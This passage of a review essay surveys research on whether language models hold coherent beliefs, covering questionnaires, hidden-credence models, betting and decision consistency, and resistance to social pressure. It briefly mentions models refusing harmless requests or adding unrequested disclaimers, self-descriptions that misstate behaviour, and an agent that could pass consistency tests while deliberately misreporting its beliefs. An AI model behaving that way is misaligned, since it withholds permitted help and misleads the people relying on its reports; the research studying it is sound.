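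The scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, although the paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.02. GPT-4o's answers therefore conflicted with each other about 32% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But many people can recognise a sonnet and can't write one. If such a person tried to write one and then admitted that the result wasn't a sonnet, this test would count that as incoherence. GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a similar case.

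A low incoherence score doesn't show that a model understands the concepts either. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly. It may have had stable but mistaken ideas, or it may have chosen easy examples when it could pick its own.

A second procedure started with general knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in a new prompt. It also graded versions in which it had planted a subtle error. Mancoridis and colleagues again doubled the share of unexpected grades, which gave an average of 0.62. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model that rejects its own answer must be wrong about either the answer or the grade, and mistakes that it both makes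 and accepts are not counted.

The two procedures gave very different pictures of the same models. These are the three models with the lowest incoherence scores and the two with the highest:

| Model | Incoherence score | Score from grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
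| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Claude scored second worst of the nine models on the first procedure but best on the second, where Gemini scored worst. So it is hard to treat either score as a measure of how incoherent a model is in general.

More recent evidence suggests that people and models at least find the same problems hard. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday causes and effects. People were right 71% of the time, and small changes in wording often caused both people and models to make mistakes. Across question categories, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with people's at 0.89.

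A keystone requires similar patterns of answers within each respondent, which similar averages don't guarantee. For example, a group of people and a model could both average 50% on questions about haikus even if each person got all of them right or all of them wrong, while the model got a random half right.

### Guessing what a model will get right

People make these inferences whenever they decide what to use a model for. Someone who wants help with customers' emails might try the model on a few and guess how it will handle the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the "human generalization function". It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

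To measure it, they asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses to questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions picked at random, participants didn't revise their estimate.

When people did change their minds, they did so systematically. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time.

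They then measured how well people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, matched the results of eight models. A belief b earned b points if the model was right and α(1 − b) points if it was wrong, and they scaled the total to run from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, people's beliefs matched GPT-4's results best, with a score of 0.569. With α set to 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, they matched GPT-4's results worst.

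Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 in the second case and the best model scored 0.392. Individual failures are more striking. Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly tracked players as they swapped positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a similar one. People may generalise too widely from a model's performance. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that when participants finished one task with ten points more confidence in an AI system, they began the next with about three to four points more, even if the tasks were unrelated. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI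 Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a model to struggle with whatever people find difficult.

A model that surprises people may still be predictable. Zhang and colleagues could usually predict which mathematics problems a model would get right, using a method that learned from other models' results instead of from human expectations. How well an observer can predict a model's answers across questions depends on what the observer knows, and experience with people may be poor preparation for predicting models.

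### Personality questionnaires

A person who says she usually makes the first move in social situations will probably also say she makes friends quickly in new places. Psychologists explain such links with a latent variable, in this case extraversion, and use factor analysis to check whether answers group together as they expect.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested whether models' answers form the same groups as people's. They gave two questionnaires, one on six broad personality traits and one on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty, to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. The people's answers to the first questionnaire grouped roughly as expected, though into seven factors instead of six. The groups for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the first factor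 consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, so it reflected the questions' phrasing rather than the traits they concerned. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.

People who scored higher on honesty and humility scored lower on all four dark traits, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. Across runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty also tended to score higher on cruelty. A researcher who looked only at average scores would have missed this pattern and might have reported only that GPT-3.5 Turbo was unusually cruel.

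The comparison has a serious weakness. Human personality factors describe lasting differences between individuals, whereas the runs of one model differed only through chance and a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that treating such runs as separate participants makes a sample look larger than it is. If one person answered the same questionnaire 400 times, her answers might vary with her mood, but nobody would expect that variation to reproduce the dimensions on which people differ.

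Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that even if a model is like one individual, honesty and the dark traits should still be related in the usual direction. This doesn't follow, because a correlation across people can reverse within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by treating each of 17 models as one individual. They used questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found the relationships that psychologists would expect. Models that endorsed more sexist statements also tended to endorse more racist ones (correlation 0.47), and models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). These correlations have the same signs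 as in people, but with only 17 models, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

However, the questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white people who were moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores had at best weak positive correlations with behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that sounded less prejudiced tended to act more prejudiced. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rejected sexist statements but used many words like "warm" in women's letters, which can count against a candidate for a senior job.

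Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They also used only one kind of task to measure behaviour on each topic. Some of the questionnaire scores were unstable too. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

### Why the answers look consistent

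Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, investigated why models' questionnaire answers are consistent. They gave eight open models questionnaires on values and personality, and measured how likely each model was to produce particular replies to 104 real requests for advice, information or opinions. An earlier study had linked these replies to values and traits by asking 681 people which ones resembled their own thinking.

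Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The average correlations between a questionnaire and the model's replies were only 0.11 to 0.31.

Items meant to measure the same trait also received similar scores on the questionnaires, but not in the replies. On the longer personality questionnaire, grouping items by trait explained 49% of the variation in scores, compared with about 9% for random grouping. In the replies, grouping items by trait explained no more of the variation than random grouping would.

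The replies were a harder test, which explains part of this contrast. Even when Song and colleagues used people's ratings of the replies, the intended value explained only 8% of the variation, compared with about 2% by chance. Longer replies are also less probable as a whole, which adds noise, but the gap in the rankings remained after a correction for length.

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising what each question was about, so they rewrote the items to make this less obvious. "Is talkative", which clearly concerns extraversion, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, a less conclusive change.

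Answers that fit together may not reflect a belief. A job applicant who notices that five questions all concern punctuality can claim to be punctual in all five answers and still arrive late every day. The answers predict one another because the applicant knows what the interviewer is asking about.

### Were the questionnaires the problem?

Models may have organised dispositions that questionnaires written for people fail to detect. Lin argues that a missing human pattern may reflect an unsuitable method rather than a lack of structure, and cites studies in which other methods did better. One study inferred values from what models wrote freely, and largely recovered the arrangement of values that psychologists have found in people. Another replaced direct questions with a test of whether models associated neutral words with positive or negative feelings. Scores on this test correlated above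 0.85 with the tone of text the models generated. But word associations are much closer to the tone of a text than a questionnaire is to a reference letter, so this result may not extend to less similar tasks.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data and mostly survived when he left out one developer's models at a time. They didn't match the five main dimensions of human personality.

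So the models' descriptions of themselves did have structure, as we would expect if the reply is right. With only 25 models, a different set might produce different factors, but the result makes it hard to argue that such descriptions are just noise.

Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. If the human questionnaires had been the only problem, the new questionnaire should have predicted these ratings.

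| Quality | Correlation between self-description and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 |

The average correlation was 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low average, because Contreras estimated that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the clearest failure. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, but models that described themselves as cautious were no more cautious in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity may be an exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be due to chance, and the models' descriptions of their own verbosity barely predicted how many words they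 wrote.

Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by a panel of three language models, but at 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who relied on the panel might have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

The wrong-instrument reply therefore seems only partly right. Better questions produced answers that predicted one another, but those answers were still a poor guide to what the models did. Even within the questionnaire, the results depended on the format of the items. Contreras had written some as statements to agree or disagree with and others as scenarios with four options. Both kinds covered the same qualities, but the models' ranking on one was unrelated to their ranking on the other.

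One possible explanation is that training gives a model a consistent way of describing itself without making its behaviour match. Its self-description would then be predictable, and perhaps coherent, but false. A person can sincerely believe that he is a good listener and still often interrupt people, and this mistake tells us little about whether his beliefs about trains or medicine guide what he does. To study a model's beliefs about other subjects, an investigator can give it cases to judge instead of asking it about itself.

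## Can one inferred belief predict a model's other answers?

Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen questions about each case, all of which depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. If a model has a degree of belief about that fact and acts on it, an observer should be able to infer that degree of belief as a single number from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

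### One hidden number per case

The number, z, lies between 0 and 1, and each case has its own. Smolin and Wilder interpret it as the model's credence that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no question, they assume that:

logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and "yes" is the answer that suits a sick patient, such as recommending a screening test. Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. Together they determine a threshold, the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. In log-odds, the threshold is −α/β. The slope, β, determines how sharply the answers change around it. For a question with a threshold of 20%, the chance of a yes would be:

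| Credence (z) | Slope of 0.5 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 88% |

When a question asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's stated figure varies randomly around an average of z. This fixes the scale. Otherwise, an investigator could shift or stretch the log-odds of every credence, adjust α and β to compensate, and get the same predictions. They also assume local independence, so z has to account for everything that links the answers. One answer helps predict another only because it is evidence about z, as a right answer in an exam is evidence of ability.

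The equation for yes-or-no questions has the same form as the two-parameter model in item response theory, σ(a(θ − b)), with cases in place of respondents.

| Item response theory | Hidden-credence model |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Case |
| Item | Question about the case |
| Ability, θ | Log-odds of the credence, logit(z) |
| Discrimination, a | Slope, β |
| Difficulty, b | Threshold in log-odds, −α/β |

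Here one model gives all the answers, so differences in what models have learned can't explain a correlation. If the answers correlate, the model treats the same patients as more likely to be sick across different questions.

The restriction to a positive slope matters because a single number can describe any behaviour if nothing limits how the answers depend on it. For example, the digits of 0.1011001110100 could list thirteen yes-or-no answers, even if the respondent had tossed a coin for each, but they would be useless for predicting unseen answers. Even a number that predicted well might not resemble a credence. A model might recommend screening when z was between 0.1 and 0.3 or above 0.6, but not between 0.3 and 0.6. If z were a credence, the model would stop recommending the test as its confidence that the patient was ill rose past 0.3.

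A positive slope rules this out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) justifies this by proving a result about anyone who at least roughly maximises expected utility. When choosing between two actions, they must become more likely to choose the one that suits a sick patient as they become more confident that the patient is sick. The proof allows for random choices and doesn't assume what the person wants.

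### Sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the cases were patients from a US health survey. In the second, the language model read a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The transcript showed only what one player would have seen, and the model judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

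For each patient, the questions were:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a figure | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
| Choice of five levels | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing the disease is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
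| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three examples describe the same choice in different words. A bet that wins 9 points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 10%, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The stated costs also balance at 10%. The other versions of these questions had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the properties of the questions from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

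They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs that a prediction ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the more capable of the nine models they tested, the index was between about 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers, compared with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question. The improvement over that baseline comes from using the model's other answers about the case.

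Less capable models were generally much less predictable. A small model such as Gemma 3 4B became more likely to say yes as z rose, but only gradually and with a lot of noise. The strongest models almost always said no below a certain credence and yes above it.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B are less complete. Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which a program couldn't read all sixteen answers, which removed 37% of this model's Werewolf cases and 20% of its experiments. The remaining cases may not be typical. The two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, lost fewer than 1% of their cases in any domain.

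For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure a model's belief by asking for it. The stated probability predicted the weaker models' other answers considerably less well.

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, in case the model's answers reflected something besides its credence, such as caution about a particular patient. Separately, they kept one number but let the chance of a yes follow a more flexible rising curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any model.

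### Predicting a new kind of answer

In these tests, the observer could learn to predict a model's bet on a new patient from how the model had made the same bet on other patients. An ordinary statistical program could learn such associations without any notion of belief. Attributing a belief to the model should also let the observer predict what the model will do when offered a kind of choice the observer has never seen it make.

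Smolin and Wilder tested this with a stricter equation:

logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The new term, τ, is the threshold that the question implies, such as 10% for the bet above. All twelve questions with a threshold, costs or a bet now share the same α and β. An observer who has estimated α and β from the threshold and cost questions can therefore predict the model's answers to the bet questions without seeing any of them.

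For the most capable models, these predictions ranked answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of their variation. They remained accurate when the observer had learned from two domains and was predicting answers to a new kind of question in the third. They were somewhat less accurate when the observer inferred z only from the probability questions and had no examples of the model judging a game of Werewolf. For weaker models, accuracy fell substantially when the kind of question or the domain was new.

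This is the study's best evidence that the hidden number works like a belief. If a model had learned a separate habit for each kind of question, its decisions about patients would do little to help an observer predict its bets on werewolves.

Each prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model could have estimated the probability afresh each time and compared it with the threshold. One could object that this is just following instructions, but it is also what acting on a belief would look like, provided the separate estimates agreed. If a model had produced a different estimate each time, its answers would have been unpredictable.

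### The wrong threshold

Neither the concordance index nor the basic equation penalises a model for applying the wrong threshold, because the equation uses whatever threshold best fits each question. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the ones the questions implied. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the implied ones. Qwen3 32B's and especially Gemma 3 4B's were further off, and they varied with whether the question mentioned a threshold, costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

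Suppose a model has a credence of 15% that a patient has kidney disease. When told to screen at 10% or above, it screens the patient. When offered a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, it declines, because it accepts bets only when its credence is at least 25%. At a credence of 15%, the bet would gain half a point on average (0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1), so the two answers conflict if the model is trying to maximise points. An observer who had learned both thresholds would still have predicted both answers from that one credence.

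Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. They point out that a model could also decline bets because it is risk-averse, in which case its answers wouldn't conflict. Risk aversion can explain the bets, but not why a model would screen at 25% when told to screen at 10%. That model has either misapplied the instruction or changed its belief about the patient.

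An investigator can't use the fitted threshold to tell these possibilities apart. In the example, the model might apply the 10% threshold correctly but divide its odds of disease by three whenever someone mentions a bet. A credence of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) would then become 10% (odds of 1 to 9), so the model would accept the bet only if its original credence was above 25%. It would give the same answers as a model with a steady credence and a threshold of 25%. To distinguish the two, the investigator needs to measure the credence again when the model decides.

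### When actions contradict stated beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They first asked each model for a probability, such as the chance that a student would drop out. In a fresh conversation, they added how bad each possible mistake would be and asked for both a probability and a decision. This let them check whether the probability had changed and, separately, whether the decision followed from the new probability.

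When the models answered without reasoning first, mentioning the costs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the costs are not evidence about the student. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model gave in the same reply.

When the models reasoned before answering, the contradiction rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the six, so many of those three models' earlier errors were probably failures to work out what their probability implied. The other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

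The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action that followed from it, without telling them the true outcomes. Training reduced both problems, but the two improvements weakened under different conditions. Models that had learned to answer without reasoning made more wrong decisions when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as an insurance policy, though their probabilities stayed almost as steady. On unfamiliar subjects, the decisions were barely worse, but the probabilities moved two to three times as much. This suggests that keeping a belief steady and acting on it are partly separate skills, so a model could have a usable belief and still act on it badly.

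*STOCKTAKE* (2026) found something similar in stronger models. It compared four models with a program at managing the stock of one product, with the same observations available to each. The models failed mostly because of their choices, not their estimates of the situation. However, the program had an advantage because it knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) seem to make a stronger case against hidden credences in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about future events, then gave them $100 to bet at the odds on a prediction market. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. All but one model had chosen the right side every time in a practice round with a fair coin,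 so most seemed to understand the task.

However, the models' bets agreed well with each other. Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise either their expected winnings or the expected logarithm of their money, which calls for smaller bets. The direction of a model's bets under the two instructions had a correlation of about 0.9, so something predictable other than the stated confidence was guiding the bets.

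It may have been a simple mistake about betting. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 85 cents. The model should bet against the event, because by its own estimate the ticket is worth only 70 cents. If it backs whichever outcome it rates more likely, it will buy the ticket. Its bets will then be consistent with each other but will contradict its stated confidence whenever the market price implies a higher probability for that outcome than the model gave. The practice round couldn't have detected this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The market's odds are also evidence about the event, but moving towards them gives the model a reason to bet less against it, not to bet on it.

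Pal and colleagues found better agreement in two simpler tests. Models were somewhat more likely to look up an answer when they had low confidence in their own, and to defend an answer when they had high confidence in it. But the relationship was often weak, and for some models confidence was almost unrelated to whether they used the search tool. The researchers concede that their measures of confidence may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on, and that a model may have no fixed belief of this kind.

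The hidden-credence model treats stated confidence as one imperfect measurement among several, so a gap between stated confidence and actions doesn't refute it. Finding that no single number linked the two would count against it. The much higher predictability that Smolin and Wilder found may be due to newer models, or to bets that had arbitrary payoffs and didn't require comparison with a market price. We can't say how much each contributed without running the same models on both tests.

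### Do models know more than they say?

A model's stated probability can also leave out information that affects its decisions. Suppose a doctor puts two patients' risk of heart disease at 30% but diagnoses it in only one of them. If patients like the one she diagnosed turn out to have the disease more often than patients like the other, her diagnoses contain information that her estimates don't.

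Yamin, Tang and colleagues looked for this in four medical tasks, using DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5. In one conversation a model gave the probability of an illness, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability included all the information the model was using, then for someone who already knew that probability, the model's decision shouldn't help predict who was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision did add information.

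Knowing the decision usually reduced the error in predicting illness by a modest amount, about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. The decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The one clear exception was Llama's judgments about children with a fever.

Some of this extra information may come from noise. If a model's stated probability varies a little around its real credence, a decision based on that credence is a second measurement of it, and will help predict the illness even if the model is withholding nothing. Combining many answers should reduce this noise. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using the credence inferred from all sixteen answers, the capable models' decisions added little information about the truth. However, the decision being tested was one of those sixteen answers, so the check was not fully independent.

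Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is honest. Yamin, Tang and colleagues show that an agent that passes both tests behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent that really has the stated credences. They note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### The model's belief or the conversation's?

So far, we have treated z as a model's single credence about each patient. But models often reason at length before they answer, and their reasoning differs between attempts. Smolin and Wilder tested whether these differences change the model's resulting belief.

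The researchers took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each. They asked how likely the unknown fact was but didn't ask for a number. They then made five copies of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability at the end of every copy. This produced 25 probabilities for each case, in five groups of five, with the same reasoning within each group.

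Typically, around half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. If the model had one credence per case and the reasoning made no difference, the groups' averages would differ only by chance. Answers within a group would be identical if the reasoning settled everything. The calculation leaves out differences between patients, so the figure isn't reasoning's share of all the variation in the model's answers.

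The reasoning affected decisions as well as stated probabilities. In a larger version of the experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all sixteen questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They then predicted some answers from other answers, given after either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the answers followed the same reasoning, but they still beat chance when the reasoning differed.

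This strengthens the case for a belief in one respect. Across patients, answers might correlate just because the model reacts to something obvious in each profile, such as old age. Within one case the profile stays the same, so only the reasoning can explain why answers that follow the same reasoning are more alike. But the link may be fairly shallow, because if the reasoning ends by calling the disease "unlikely", a model could answer every later question by rereading that word. A person who relied on her notes this way would still be acting on a view she had reached, though the notes would hold much of that view.

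Philosophers have asked the related question of what has the beliefs, if language models have any. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. One is the model itself, meaning the fixed set of numbers produced by training. Goldstein and Lederman reject this candidate, arguing that a model's behavior varies too much between contexts for any one set of beliefs to predict it. Another candidate is a particular computer running the model, but a conversation may move between several computers, each of which may handle many other conversations.

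Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the "virtual instance", the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever machines run it. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the "thread", which is tied to the conversation and its memory. If a company switches models partway through a conversation, the thread continues but the virtual instance ends.

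Jonathan Birch objects that the only lasting connections between the steps of a conversation are the transcript and the fact that similar models process it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also keeps internal records of the earlier text and uses them to produce each new word. After about a hundred words, Llama 3 70B uses about 64,000 separate streams of this information to predict the next one. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views that attribute beliefs to a persona, a character the model adopts. One attributes them to the persona within a single conversation, and the other to the persona wherever it appears.

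The branching experiment can't settle Birch's dispute with them, because copies of the same text give the model the same internal records and the same transcript. But it makes the choice between model and instance a matter of degree. Before a conversation starts, what a model usually says about such cases best predicts its answer, but once it has reasoned about a case, its answers in that conversation are a better guide. To compare the instance with the thread, an investigator could have a second model continue from the first model's reasoning and measure how much of the first model's view carries over.

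Neither model in this experiment was among the strongest in the study. A stronger model might reach similar conclusions more often, so the instance would matter less, or its reasoning might influence its answers more.

### One unknown at a time

All sixteen questions about a patient concern kidney disease, so the test shows whether a model's answers about kidney disease fit together, but not whether they fit with its other beliefs. A model could act on a 40% chance that a patient has chronic kidney disease, but answer questions about chronic illness in general as if the patient had a 10% chance of having any chronic illness. Each set of answers would be perfectly predictable from its own hidden credence, but the two credences can't both be right.

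For the same reason, if adding a second hidden number doesn't improve predictions, that isn't evidence that a model's beliefs are unified. When every question depends on the same fact, one number might be enough to predict the answers of even a model with badly fragmented beliefs.

The gap matters in practice because Andrews and Sarkar found that models' probabilities for related events often don't fit together. Yamin, Tang and colleagues checked both kinds of consistency in the same models. Like Potash, they used the law of total probability, here by leaving out one detail about the patient. The models' probabilities disagreed with each other much more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not reliably do better on this check.

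To learn how a model's belief about kidney disease connects to its other beliefs, an investigator has to ask it about other facts, such as what the kidneys do and what damages them.

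## Do answers about related facts show how firmly a belief is held?

A student who has only memorised that Canberra is the capital of Australia might give in if three classmates insist on Sydney. Another student, who also knows that parliament sits in Canberra and that the city was founded because Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, has reasons to hold out. Both would keep giving the same answer if a teacher repeated the question, so the teacher would have to ask about related facts or apply pressure to tell them apart.

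Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a language model's answers about related facts predict how reliably it keeps its original answer under pressure. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when its supposed peers all named him.

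### A score for the surroundings

Xu and colleagues suppose that a model that answers correctly is either in a "structured" state, where it understands the subject and answers related questions correctly too, or in an "unstructured" state, where it has memorised one fact in isolation. To judge which state a model is in, they ask about neighbour facts, which are closely tied to the target fact, such as its preconditions and consequences. For example, one target question asks in which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began. The answer is Belfast, and the neighbour questions include whether Belfast is in Waldo County and whether it is on the coast.

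Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score multiplies how often the model gets the target right, p, by the geometric mean of how often it gets each of the m neighbours right:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right at rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Its score is the geometric mean of these rates, the fourth root of their product (0.09), which is about 0.55. This is lower than their ordinary average of 0.65 because a single low rate reduces the geometric mean more. Changing only the third rate could move the score anywhere from zero, if the model always missed that neighbour, to 0.82, if it never did.

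Xu and colleagues justify the score with Bayes' theorem. A model in the structured state should get nearly all the neighbours right, while one in the unstructured state should do little better than guessing, which has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight yes-or-no questions right. If those are the only two possibilities, a perfect score is strong evidence for the structured state. But a model that had memorised all nine facts separately would also get a perfect score.

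### Which answers survive?

The researchers collected about eight neighbours for each of 2,000 facts that don't change over time. For each of four models, they took the facts the model answered correctly with perfect consistency and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. They then put one piece of misleading material in the prompt, either from other agents or from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. Some of this material contained the wrong answer, presented as true, and the rest contained only true statements about something the model might confuse with the right answer.

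The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

| Model | Agents: high-score facts | Agents: low-score facts | Sources: high-score facts | Sources: low-score facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

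The gap between high-score and low-score facts was about 10 or 11 percentage points when the pressure came from other agents, and about 8 to 10 when it came from sources. Xu and colleagues also found a gap in Qwen2.5 models of many sizes, and it did not clearly shrink as the models grew.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers applied the pressure. In one series of tests on Qwen3, unanimous opposition reduced accuracy to 81% for high-score facts and 62% for low-score facts, far above the 33.8% in the first experiment. When one agent out of six gave the right answer, accuracy rose markedly for both groups. The psychologist Solomon Asch found the same effect in his conformity experiments, where a single dissenter made it much easier for people to resist the majority. Some of the models' errors may therefore reflect conformity without any change of belief.

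An investigator could check this by asking the related questions again after pressuring the model. If the model really came to believe that Palis held the post, it should also change its answers about what Viana was doing in 2012.

### Coherence or knowledge?

The neighbour score counts correct answers, so it mixes coherence with knowledge. A model with a coherent and firm set of false beliefs, such as one that always treated Lyon as the capital of France, would score zero for that fact. A wrong answer to a neighbour question also doesn't have to conflict with the target. One target question was about a song from *Moon Safari*, an album by the French duo Air, and one neighbour question was whether the song came out before 1999. A model could know the album well and still get the year wrong.

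A fact's popularity could also explain the results. Xu and colleagues had another model rate each fact's popularity from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for high-score facts and about 4 for low-score facts. The low-score facts were also more difficult. Famous things probably appear more often in a model's training data. This repetition could make the model's answer firm and also teach it the neighbouring facts, even if those facts did nothing to support the answer. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help separate these explanations.

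Some individual failures do suggest that it matters when a model doesn't reliably know related facts. One model consistently and correctly answered that the railway began in Belfast, and added that Belfast is in Waldo County. But when the researchers asked directly whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After they showed it a passage that placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in that county, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction, which was wrong but better fitted its denial that Belfast is in the county.

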